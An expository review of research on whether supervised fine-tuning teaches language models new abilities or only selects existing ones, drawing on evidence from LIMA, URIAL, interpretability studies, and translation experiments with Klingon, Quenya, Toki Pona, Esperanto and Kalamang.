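# When supervised fine-tuning teaches a language model something new

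## The claim that fine-tuning selects rather than teaches, and how to test it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training of a language model on example inputs paired with the outputs the model should give. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, or to fit a model to a particular job. Many researchers think the model could already do nearly everything it does after SFT, and that SFT only selects one persona, style and set of skills from the many already there. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls a version of this selection view a "dominant perspective" on what SFT does.

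*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) says that whether fine-tuning selects or teaches matters for safety and for capability evaluation, the testing of what a model can do. If fine-tuning only surfaces abilities the model already has, a tester who prompts it thoroughly enough can learn roughly what anyone could later fine-tune it to do. Prompting alone won't show this if fine-tuning can also teach new abilities.

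### How a language model gets its training

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, developers show it an enormous body of text and adjust its weights (the numbers that determine its output) so that it assigns a high probability to each token that comes next. The result is a base model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains why this simple objective produces broad ability: to continue a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, a model has to be able to multiply.

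A base model makes a poor assistant because it may well follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. But a developer can get a rudimentary assistant from it without training, by writing the prompt as a dialogue and letting the model fill in the assistant's part. This uses in-context learning, in which the model does a task from examples or reference material in the prompt. Its weights don't change, so the effect disappears without the prompt.

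SFT does change the weights. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the quantity that training tries to make small (the loss) as

L = − Σ log p(y | x)

where x is a prompt, y the response that the trainer wants, p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to that response, and the sum runs over all the examples. A response is a string of tokens, so log p(y | x) is itself a sum with one term for each token, given the prompt and the response so far. The prompt's own tokens earn no term. Practitioners call this masking the prompt.

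In continued pre-training the developer goes back to plain text, usually from a new domain or language, and counts the loss on every token.

Either kind of training can adjust all of a model's weights or only a small number of parameters. LoRA, the most common way to train fewer parameters, leaves the original weights fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, to a weight matrix W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns and the correction has rank 16, the trainer adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, report that LoRA trains less than 1% as many parameters as the model has, and they list this as one of the three usual arguments that fine-tuning selects rather than teaches. The other two are that a few examples are often enough and that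 sometimes a prompt works without any fine-tuning.

### The evidence for selection

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the claim that a few examples are enough, and gave the standard wording of the view that fine-tuning selects rather than teaches. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that makes a model behave as an assistant, teaches it which formats to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment. The team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta's LLaMA family on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote most of the rest.

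Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also beat a copy of the same base model that the team had fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Two smaller results are perhaps stronger evidence for selection. The training set held no multi-turn conversations, yet the model could carry one on. It also held only 13 examples of how to handle a harmful request, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Thirteen examples can hardly teach a model what harm is, but they can show it how to respond to harmful requests if it already represents the concept.

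*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) replaces fine-tuning with a prompt. Its method, URIAL, puts the same 1,011 tokens before every question, consisting of general instructions and three worked examples in the style of a polished assistant. OpenAI models graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With this prompt, the base version of Mistral-7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for Mistral's own fine-tuned version. The base version of Llama-2-70B also scored slightly higher than its official chat version (4.74 to 4.67), while the weaker Llama-2-7B scored slightly lower than its chat version (4.33 to 4.47).

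The same team had a chat model write an answer, then checked how the base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in stylistic tokens, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry".

This statistic is weaker evidence than it looks. At every position the base model sees the chat model's own preceding words, which make most tokens easy to predict. Two models can also agree on nearly every token and still give different answers, because a single token can decide whether an answer is right. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, where the problem is to total a bakery bill. The base model preferred an 8 where the chat model wrote a 6, which would have changed the correct total of $694 to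 $894.

A third body of evidence comes from inside the network. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features match a recognisable concept, such as Python code. The team built dictionaries of 65,536 features from six base models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them unchanged to the chat versions. The dictionaries' descriptions of internal activity got only 7 to 9% worse, and most of the loss came from the switch to chat text rather than the change of model. However, the chat models activated different features. On tokens where the two models' internal states differed most, the overlap between their active features was only 10 to 50%. The team concludes that fine-tuning leads models to use existing concepts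 in new contexts.

They tested the idea on refusal in one small Gemma model. From the base model's dictionary, they picked the 64 features that responded most strongly when the chat model processed harmful requests, and combined them into a single direction. Removing that direction from the chat model's activity cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. So the base model's dictionary contained features the chat model used to refuse, but the base model did not use them that way. Only 5 of the 64 were also selected when the team chose features from the base model's activity.

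*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) showed that an earlier tool had labelled concepts as new to chat models when the base models also had them, which favours the selection view. But with a better tool, it still found some features specific to the chat model, including ones for false information and for personal questions. Chopra found that fine-tuning barely changed the direction of the raw activity (similarity above 0.96), while the similarity of the active features fell as low as 0.56. That fits drift, but Chopra started from an instruction-tuned model, so the result is only indirect evidence about the step from base model to assistant.

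A more important reason for caution is that a shared dictionary of features doesn't mean shared knowledge. English words can describe the grammar of an unknown language, and a network could similarly encode a new rule by connecting old features in a new way, so the dictionary would still fit even though the ability was new. Galichin and colleagues tested causation only for refusal, and they say that tool use and reasoning still need the same test.

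### From persona to capability

Nearly all of this evidence concerns an assistant's persona, tone and willingness to comply with requests. The selection view explains these very well. Marks and colleagues state the persona version most fully. They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters in pre-training, and that each later training pair raises the weight of the characters who would give that answer to that prompt. Anthropic's work on the *assistant axis*, a direction in a model's internal activity associated with the assistant persona, supports them. The researchers found that direction in base models too, where it was already linked to therapists, consultants and coaches.

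Marks and colleagues, who set out *the persona selection model*, allow that fine-tuning can also teach new capabilities. Their example is the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call tools, which no character in the pre-training text knows.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is much broader, since it covers knowledge and capabilities in general. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, split it into three claims: that all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, that later training is largely about style and adds no capabilities, and that a small number of examples is enough to reach peak performance on a task. They then fine-tuned base models on increasing amounts of task data. On school mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, much as the hypothesis predicts, but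 reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew.

One of their comparisons also casts doubt on the original evidence, because it shows that a preference test can miss correctness almost completely. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 mathematics examples. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the LIMA team's own prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24%.

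Chen and colleagues measured how much of the change is style. They froze every layer of a base model except the last, which turns the model's internal state into token probabilities, and trained that layer to imitate the chat model. Any gains this recovers must come from restyling, because the earlier computation stays the same. The training recovered all of the chat model's gains in safety and in avoiding toxic text, 78% of the gains in truthfulness and 58% of those in mathematics.

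So later training does more than restyle, but that doesn't show that it teaches the model anything new. A base model that solves a kind of problem one time in twenty and a fine-tuned model that solves it half the time may have the same ability at different levels of reliability. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precisely defined in this debate, and they restate the hypothesis in bits of information to provide a precise definition. Without one, a defender of selection can attribute almost any improvement to selection of an existing ability.

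### What a real counterexample needs

The most common mistake is to take a low score before training as proof that the model lacks the ability. In Lin and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 out of 5, and 1.57 on safety, when it got each question in a bare template. With the URIAL prompt, the same weights scored 4.33 and 4.29. Chen and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. The base version of Llama-2-7B solved 3.7% of problems, and retraining only its last layer raised that to 14.0%. A base model can fail because it rambles, doesn't stop, or answers in a form that the scoring program can't read. Its score on a zero-shot test, one with no examples in the prompt, reflects all of these failures as well as ignorance.

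*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) offers a better way to tell selecting from teaching. Suppose a response has probability p_demo in the demonstrations and p₀ under the base model. To match the demonstrations, training has to multiply the response's probability by p_demo / p₀. While p₀ is reasonably large, training can be described as selecting something already present in the model. As p₀ approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit and that description no longer fits. Because a language model never gives any text a probability of exactly zero, Li and Liu consider what the model can produce in practice, with a finite amount of sampling and search, which they call its accessible support. Elicitation raises the probability of a response within this support, while creation changes the support itself.

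Four checks follow for anyone who claims that SFT taught a model something:

1. The ability is absent before training, even with fair prompting and repeated sampling.
2. Putting reference material in the prompt does not give the same result.
3. The trained model succeeds on a held-out test, made of items that were not in the training data.
4. The model could not have guessed the right output from what it already knew.

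Fair prompting means clear instructions, several worked examples, and a scorer that accepts a right answer in the wrong format. Repeated sampling can reveal rare successes that a single attempt would usually miss. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds in 1% of single attempts therefore has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred. Li and Liu warn that when training makes such rare successes common, the improvement is especially easy to mistake for a new capability.

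Sampling can, however, overstate or understate what a model can do. A hundred attempts at a yes-or-no question will include the right answer by luck. A hundred attempts at a long procedure may miss an ability the model nearly has. If the procedure has twenty steps and the model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will complete all twenty about once in a million tries. Li and Liu place such cases behind a "barrier" and count crossing it as closer to creation. A defender of selection can fairly object that every step was within reach, so long outputs need to be tested step by step as well as whole. For any task, a failure to find the ability shows only that nobody elicited it with a given amount of effort.

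Comparing fine-tuning with providing reference material separates a missing skill from missing information. Raghavendra and colleagues collected 100 news events from after their base model's training data ended, and wrote one direct question and one two-step reasoning question about each. Fine-tuning on the direct questions and their answers raised the score on the two-step questions from 12% to 37%. Placing the event in the prompt, without fine-tuning on it, gave 34%, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 100 questions. The model used the information it had learned in training about as well as information in its prompt. A case like this counts against the claim that all knowledge comes from pre-training, but not against the claim about capabilities, because a defender can say that the relevant capability was reading, which the model already had.

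The same experiment shows why held-out items matter. Accuracy on the direct questions rose from 8% to 65%, but those questions were in the training set. In a variant that also put the event in the prompt, accuracy reached 100%, which the authors attributed to memorisation.

A model can also answer correctly by guessing. The base model got 12 of the two-step questions right before it had seen any of the events. One question was who fathered the artist with Spotify's most streamed song of 2023, and the answer depends on knowing that the artist was Miley Cyrus. A model with older data could name a famous singer's father and sometimes be right. Guessing becomes a serious rival explanation when new material resembles old. Someone who reads Spanish can already understand much of a Portuguese newspaper, so testing their Portuguese after lessons would overstate how much the lessons taught them.

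Few tasks meet the requirements for both held-out success and unguessable answers, because the two conflict. An isolated fact is hard to guess, but learning it doesn't help with other facts. School mathematics carries over to new problems, but any base model's training data contains a great deal of it. A system of rules meets both requirements if it is regular enough to extend to unseen items and too arbitrary for anyone to work out beforehand. Examples are the grammar and vocabulary of an unfamiliar language and the interface of a software library published after the model's training data ended.

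### Fine-tuning or more pre-training

A defender of the claim can also reply that a case where fine-tuning taught something new wasn't really SFT. This reply is possible because there is no sharp boundary between SFT and continued pre-training. Both minimise the same next-token loss. They differ in the type of data (demonstrations or plain text), the amount of it, and whether the prompt's tokens count towards the loss. Zhao and colleagues conclude that SFT shares its basic optimisation dynamics with pre-training and differs mainly in the scale of the data. The loss also doesn't restrict SFT to familiar behaviour. As Li and Liu observe, the supervised loss doesn't specify where the target outputs come from, and if those outputs contain information that the model lacks, training pushes that information into the weights.

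The reply is fair in some cases. Training on millions of sentences in a new language, with the loss on every token, is very different from training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, even if engineers call both fine-tuning. Masking is a poorer way to draw the distinction, because if each prompt is an English sentence and each response is its translation into a new language, the masked loss still covers every word written in the new language.

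The form of the data does affect what a model can do with it, so the labels are meaningful. When Raghavendra and colleagues continued pre-training the base model on their 100 news events as plain text for three passes, it answered 16% of the two-step questions, barely more than the 12% it answered with no training. When they trained it on the same events as questions and answers, it answered 37%.

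## Invented languages: Klingon and Quenya against Esperanto

The linguist Marc Okrand made up most of the words of Klingon for the *Star Trek* films, and a reader can't work out from English, Latin or Chinese that *laD* means "read". Esperanto took most of its words from European languages, so someone who reads French can already follow a good deal of it. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model on languages of both kinds with the same recipe. This is nearly a controlled test of the selection view, because the model, the task and the scoring stay the same while the amount the model could know in advance varies a great deal, but the languages also differ in grammar and in what people have written in them.

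Linguists call borrowed vocabularies *a posteriori* and made-up ones *a priori*. In Interlingua, which draws on English and the Romance languages, the phrase "born free and equal" from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights is *nasce libere e equal*. In Kotava, whose creator made up the words, it is *sokoblir nuyaf is miltaf*.

### One model, eight languages

The team collected sentences in 21 invented languages and paired each with its English equivalent. Eight languages had more than 20,000 pairs, enough for the main training experiment. Klingon and Quenya, one of Tolkien's Elvish languages, have made-up words. Esperanto, Ido, Interlingua and Lingua Franca Nova are international languages with borrowed words. The other two are Lojban, which its designers based on formal logic, and Toki Pona, which has about 130 words. The team held back a tenth of each language's pairs for testing, up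 to 1,000 pairs per language.

The team fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, using a separate rank-16 LoRA adapter for each language. Each sentence pair became two training examples, one in each direction, and only the tokens of the translation counted towards the loss. The team saved a copy of the model after 1,024 training tokens and again each time the total doubled, up to 1,048,576. The final total is not much larger than LIMA's training set, so a defender of the selection view can't easily dismiss the experiment as continued pre-training.

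For scoring they used chrF++, which breaks the model's translation and a reference translation into runs of one to six characters and of one or two words. If P is the share of the model's runs that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's runs that the model produced, the score is

F = 5PR / (4P + R)

multiplied by 100. The formula gives R more weight than P. Two unrelated texts in the same alphabet still share some letters, so even nonsense earns a few points.

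These are the scores for translation from English, by number of training tokens:

| Language | Untrained | 16,384 | 65,536 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klingon | 7.9 | 8.9 | 14.3 | 34.9 | 56.5 |
| Quenya | 8.6 | 11.3 | 28.3 | 50.7 | 68.3 |
| Lojban | 9.0 | 8.2 | 14.0 | 26.6 | 43.5 |
| Toki Pona | 13.3 | 26.8 | 43.4 | 52.1 | 59.6 |
| Lingua Franca Nova | 30.3 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 59.9 | 64.2 |
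| Ido | 37.5 | 42.1 | 44.4 | 47.8 | 51.0 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 50.5 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 54.3 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 60.3 | 64.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 |

Translation into English shows the same split. Klingon rose from 9.7 to 55.4 and Quenya from 19.6 to 74.2, while Esperanto rose only from 60.5 to 63.0. The training covered both directions, so success in both doesn't show that the model learned a word in one direction and reversed it on its own. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that fine-tuning on "A is B" does not teach "B is A".

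Quenya gained 65% of the distance from its starting score to 100, Klingon 53%, Interlingua 30% and Esperanto about 10%. The extra room to rise from a low starting score therefore explains little of the gap.

### Was the ability absent beforehand?

The borrowed languages help answer this, because they show what the untrained model could do with the same prompt. Asked for "This country is small" in Interlingua, it wrote *Ille pais es parve*, one word away from the reference, *Iste pais es parve*. Asked for "A woman is reading" in Klingon, it wrote *QaD nIj*, where the reference was *laDtaH be'*. So the model could follow the request and answer in the right form, but it hadn't learned the Klingon. The ten open-weight models the team tested did so badly with made-up vocabularies that copying out the English sentence would have scored 1.8 points higher on average.

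The test could have been more generous. The team took only the model's most probable answer for each sentence and gave no worked examples. Repeated sampling might have produced a few correct sentences, but probably not many, because an arbitrary vocabulary is hard to guess. The team's Klingon word list has 1,427 entries, so someone who picked five at random would match a given five-word sentence about once in six million billion tries.

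Jeong and colleagues tested reference material in the prompt by supplying, for each word of a sentence in an invented language, the dictionary entry with the closest spelling. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's scores for translating into English by an average of 9.8 points for made-up vocabularies and 5.1 for borrowed ones. Training raised scores for Klingon and Quenya by an average of 50.2 points. But matching by spelling often finds the wrong entry when a word has prefixes and suffixes, and the prompt included no grammar, so 9.8 points is a low estimate of how much a prompt can help. Researchers have tried including a grammar book in the prompt for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea.

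A rank-16 adapter is small compared with the model, but across the couple of hundred matrices in a model of this size, it adds tens of millions of parameters. That is plenty for a vocabulary, which weakens the argument that LoRA trains too few parameters to teach much.

### Two learning curves

The languages with borrowed vocabularies start with fairly high scores and mostly improve steadily. Klingon and Quenya first get slightly worse (Klingon falls to 4.3 after 2,048 tokens), stay low until about 16,000 tokens, then climb steeply. By the end, both score higher than Esperanto. However, each language has its own test sentences, so small differences between languages mean little.

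The plot makes the flat stretch look longer than it is because its horizontal axis is logarithmic, which makes even steady progress look flat at first and then steep. Klingon gained 1 point in the first 16,000 tokens, 1.4 in the next 16,000, and then about 2 per 16,000 until 131,000 tokens, after which it slowed. Its roughly 39,000 training pairs come to about a million tokens, so the flat stretch covers less than 2% of the training. The first 16,000 tokens are about 600 pairs and about 20 weight updates.

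The contrast with the languages that borrow their vocabulary remains after this correction. Over the same 16,000 tokens, Lingua Franca Nova rose from 30.3 to 45.9. This is selection, or close to it, because a model that can already read Spanish and French only has to learn which of the familiar forms the language uses, and a few hundred examples help a lot with that. Klingon had no such early jump. Its score rose gradually over hundreds of thousands of tokens, as one would expect if the model had to learn the words one by one.

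It is less clear why there is a flat stretch at all. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a longer flat stretch in small models trained from scratch on made-up biographies. The models first learned general statistics about the facts in the biographies, then stalled while they developed the internal circuits for looking up a person, and only then learned individual facts, such as where each person was born. Perhaps Qwen3.5-9B likewise learns what Klingon looks like before it learns what the words mean. But it must have already acquired circuits for recalling facts during pre-training, so this is an analogy at most.

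The results for Lojban show that the important factor is whether the model can recognise the words. Jeong and colleagues class Lojban's vocabulary as borrowed, but add that it looks little like any natural language. Lojban's score was 9.0 before training and 8.2 after 16,384 tokens, then climbed much as Klingon's did.

The team also checked whether the made-up languages behave this way because they come from fiction. They trained the model on Kotava, a language invented for international use, with fewer than 5,000 pairs. Its curve followed the average of Klingon and Quenya for as long as the data lasted. The pattern held in three other models. Qwen3.5-2B has less than a quarter of the main model's parameters, yet its Quenya score rose from 7.7 to 63.9, close to the larger model's 68.3. If the training had mainly brought out Quenya that the models had already learned, one might expect the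 larger model to have had more of it to bring out.

### The hovercraft and the eels

Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so speakers have to combine them to describe most things. To show how the model learned to do this, Jeong and colleagues followed its translation of "My hovercraft is full of eels" through the checkpoints. The reference translation literally means "(many) rope fish are in my water-moving house".

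The untrained model wrote *mi li pona e eels* ("I fix 'eels'"), which is ungrammatical and leaves the hard word in English. After 4,096 tokens it wrote the Toki Pona for "I want an emotional house", and after 16,384 the Toki Pona for "A day is in water of water of water". Both used only Toki Pona words but made no sense as translations. After 65,536 tokens, part of the meaning had returned in *tomo mi li jo e eel mute*, "My house has many 'eel's". After 262,144 tokens the model wrote *tomo tawa telo mi li jo e kala linja*, literally "My water-moving house has a rope fish". This includes phrases for both the hovercraft and the eel but omits that the hovercraft is full.

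The team takes this as the model gradually learning to break complex ideas into simple ones. The choice of sentence casts some doubt on that. It is an old Monty Python joke that language enthusiasts like to translate, and Language Hat's blog post *the hovercraft and the eels* describes a long list of versions, including some in invented languages. Omniglot's *Useful phrases in Toki Pona*, one of the benchmark's sources, gives four versions in Toki Pona. One is identical to the reference. All four call eels *kala linja*, and two contain the exact words that end the model's last sentence, *li jo e kala linja*. If any of these were in the training set, the model could have joined two phrases it had seen. A sentence about something nobody had yet described in Toki Pona would have been a better test.

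### Web exposure, spelling and stock phrases

Material in all these languages is publicly available. MIT News mentions learning texts for Klingon and a Duolingo course. The public sentence collection Tatoeba held over 56,000 Toki Pona sentences by March 2024, according to the *Tatoeba* page on sona pona, a Toki Pona wiki. The benchmark draws on the same collection, so the pre-training data may well have included some of the test sentences.

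Exposure of this kind should have raised the scores before training as well as after it, but the scores before training were close to zero. Pre-training may still have left traces that were too faint to show in any output but made the languages quicker to relearn. To estimate exposure, Jeong and colleagues searched the pre-training corpus of OLMo-2, an open model, for short strings from each language. Among languages with borrowed vocabularies, those that appeared more often got better translations (correlations of 0.73 and 0.56 for the two directions). Among languages with made-up vocabularies, scores stayed about the same however often they appeared, but this is weak evidence because only five of the 21 languages have such vocabularies.

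Larger models have evidently learned some Klingon from the web. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash both translated "A woman is reading" correctly without extra training. Fine-tuning them on Klingon might do little more than select from what they already know, so whether a dataset teaches something new depends on the model as well as the data.

A more basic problem is that the score, chrF++, mostly compares runs of characters. In Klingon, *laD be'* means "a woman reads" and *laDbe'* means "she does not read", but chrF++ would give one most of the points for the other. Jeong and colleagues tried to check whether chrF++ tracks meaning by translating English into an invented language and back. They compared the resulting English with the original using both chrF++ and BERTScore, which compares meanings rather than spellings. The two scores correlated well, at 0.83 for the trained models. But this only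 shows that chrF++ works on English, and no speaker of Klingon or Quenya judged the translations.

The test sentences may also be too similar to the training sentences. The team removed near-duplicates, but it drew both sets for each language from the same pool, and parts of that pool are formulaic. For both Klingon and Quenya, it includes translations of the video game Minecraft, whose language files contain many short menu labels such as "Done". Another Klingon source is labelled "33k", so it may account for most of the 40,167 Klingon pairs, and its author's habits would then appear in both the training and test sets. Quenya's final score for translation into English, 74.2, is almost the same as Interlingua's 74.3, even though an English speaker can half read Interlingua and can't read Quenya at all. The most likely explanation is that the Quenya sentences resemble one another.

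So the scores probably overstate how well the model would translate a Klingon letter or an original poem in Quenya. But the model did learn something new, because even a familiar template has to be filled with the right word, which the model couldn't supply before training.

### New labels for old concepts

A defender of the selection view can accept all this and reply that training on Klingon taught the model nothing about the world. On this view, the model already had concepts of reading and of a woman, and training only added new words for them.

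There is good evidence that models represent meaning in a form that several languages share. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared models' internal states for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In the middle layers, a sentence's state was more similar to its translation's than to an unrelated sentence's. When Llama-3, which was pre-trained mostly on English, processed Chinese text, its states from about the middle layers until nearly the last were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one. Intervening on these states in English also changed the output, so the model uses the shared form. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move a text's representation between this shared space and a language-specific one, and suggests that languages close to English, such as Dutch, need fewer of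 them.

Jeong and colleagues adapted Wu's measure to see whether training connects the new words to these meanings. For each language they drew 100 words from a dictionary, each with its English meaning. At every layer they took the model's internal state at the last token of the word and at the last token of the meaning, and calculated

S = S_pos − S_neg

where S_pos is the average similarity between a word and its own meaning, and S_neg the average over the 9,900 mismatched pairs. The subtraction is necessary because any two internal states tend to be somewhat similar. Averaged over the layers and the eight languages, S rose as training went on. The model had trained on sentences and not on the dictionary, so it had worked out from whole sentences what at least some individual words meant. This is what attaching labels to existing concepts should look like.

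The best precedent for the reply is an older paper, *On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama, 2019). They took a model trained only on English and froze everything except the table of vectors that represent its tokens. For each new language, they trained a new table on that language's Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned the model in English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and swapped in the new table. Across 15 languages, it averaged only 3.3 points less than models trained on English and the other language together. The gap fell to 1.1 points when they added noise during fine-tuning and learned separate position vectors for each language, which let the model adjust to a different word order. A network trained on English could therefore understand Turkish or Chinese rather well with little more than new token vectors.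 The paper did not test whether the model could write in those languages, which is harder.

*Neologism learning* is an even purer case. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) describes freezing the whole model, adding a new word and training only its vector until the word brings out a chosen kind of answer. Nobody has shown that Klingon works this way. Jeong and colleagues' adapters changed every linear layer, so their experiment can't separate new labels from new processing. Training only the token vectors on Klingon and comparing the scores would separate the two.

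If the reply is right and the model gained only labels, it defends only the claim that fine-tuning adds no new concepts. The superficial alignment hypothesis is broader because it covers knowledge, and a vocabulary is knowledge. Even a fluent Klingon speaker has to look up a new word rather than derive it, because the Klingon Language Institute's *New Klingon Words* accepts only words that come from Okrand. Labels can also amount to a lot of data. Artetxe and colleagues' tables had 32,000 entries of 768 numbers each, about 25 million numbers for one language, and we can estimate how many bits it takes to learn a vocabulary.

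A language also has rules for combining its words. The Klingon sentence *LaDtaH be'* puts the verb first and marks the continuing action with a suffix, so translating word for word from English would produce incorrect Klingon. Existing meanings seem to help a model learn these rules too. In *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), Llama3.2-3B learned heavily restructured versions of a natural language as long as the changes preserved the meaning.

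But models can learn rules without meanings. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, invented languages that have grammar but no meaning. To generate a string, they began with a start symbol and kept replacing symbols, choosing at random among the permitted replacements, until only tokens such as digits remained. These strings were not on the web. The team trained 18 models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and tested whether each one assigned a higher probability to unseen correct strings than to strings with a single error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, all the models scored above 0.99 after about 512 examples.

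The training was closer to continued pre-training than to ordinary SFT, since it adjusted all the weights and counted the loss on every token, and digit strings are very different from Klingon. Still, "new labels for old concepts" can't describe what these models learned. A defender can say at most that they already had a general skill at picking up patterns, which is partly true. With up to 32 strings in the prompt and no training, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B scored at least 0.75, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed below 0.6. In tests on Qwen-2.5-7B, prompting worked worst when the strings used tokens that the model had rarely seen in pre-training, while fine-tuning was much less affected. What the models learned was also specific to one grammar. They still did well when a single rule changed, but not when more did, whether they had learned from the prompt or from training.

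## Natural languages with little written text: Kalamang, and scripts the model cannot read

About 130 people speak Kalamang, most of them on the largest of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. A model may have picked up some Klingon from fan sites during pre-training, but it is much less likely to have picked up Kalamang, which *Cartridges* (2025) describes as having "virtually no web presence". Garrett Tanzer and colleagues built the benchmark Machine Translation from One Book around a 500-page Kalamang grammar by the linguist Eline Visser. A system gets the grammar, a word list and 375 sentence pairs, and has to translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

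### One book, three models

The benchmark's designers wanted to know whether a language model could translate with the book in its prompt. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, also tried training. They extracted about 1,200 example sentences with English translations from the book and fine-tuned three models on them. NLLB-1.3B is a translation model that Meta trained on some 200 languages, not including Kalamang. Llama-3.1-8B is a general base model, which the team trained with a rank-16 LoRA adapter and a masked prompt. The third was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had already been through instruction tuning, the kind of SFT that turns a base model into an assistant. These are the chrF++ scores on 100 test sentences:

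| Model | Where the 1,200 pairs went | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | nowhere | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | prompt | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | fine-tuning | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat version) | nowhere | 2.7 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat version) | prompt | 7.3 | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base version) | fine-tuning | 18.5 | 23.0 |
| NLLB-1.3B | fine-tuning | 34.2 | 28.6 |

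NLLB's training took an hour on one graphics processor. Translating into Kalamang, it scored 7.6 points higher than Gemini with the same pairs in its prompt, and came within 0.2 points of Gemini with the whole book. Translating into English, it lost to Gemini by 4.5 points. A likely reason is that Gemini writes much better English and can build a plausible sentence around a few words it recognises, but its pre-training gives it little help in writing Kalamang.

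Fine-tuning Gemini itself taught it something, but much less than it could use from its prompt. Aycock and colleagues suspect that the model's extensive instruction tuning interfered, though they didn't test this.

Whether sentence pairs help more in the prompt or as training data seems to depend on how well a model uses a long prompt. Llama used long prompts poorly and gained more from training, at least when translating into Kalamang. Gemini used them well but did even better with a shorter prompt. Given only the pairs most similar to the test sentence, five for each word, it scored 38.9 into Kalamang, higher than any model fine-tuned on the same 1,200 pairs. Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together. Linguists often gloss example sentences, labeling each part of each word with its meaning or function. With glossed pairs in the prompt, the fine-tuned Llama scored 28.8 into Kalamang,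 compared with 20.3 for the chat version with the same prompt.

So Kalamang resembles the case of the 100 news events. The sentence pairs gave the models knowledge they lacked, but a defender can say that Gemini could already translate when given reference material, and that fine-tuning just stores the material in a different place.

None of these systems translates well, and the test is small and fairly easy. The test sentences have also been online since 2020 as part of a dictionary. This matters little for the comparison, because Gemini translated very poorly at first, without help. For example, it translated a sentence about chopping a boat's keel as "The young man is very strong."

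### Why example sentences beat grammar

The example sentences make up less than a fifth of the grammar book. With only those sentences in the prompt, Gemini scored 30.8 translating into Kalamang and 34.7 into English. With only the explanations, which are more than four times as long, it scored 22.6 and 27.5. With the whole book, it scored 34.4 in both directions. This suggests the explanations add 3.6 points into Kalamang, but the difference shrinks to 0.7 when the prompt has the same sentences neatly formatted with their glosses.

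Vocabulary accounts for most of this. Aycock and colleagues counted how many of the words in the correct translations appeared anywhere in each prompt. Across prompts, this share explained 84% of the variation in scores for translation into Kalamang and 87% for translation into English. A sentence pair supplies several words along with evidence of what they mean. A paragraph of grammar may use a hundred words to explain one suffix, and Visser wrote her grammar for linguists rather than learners. To use a statement such as "this ending derives adjectives from verbs", a model has to work out how it applies to a particular word, which a sentence pair already shows.

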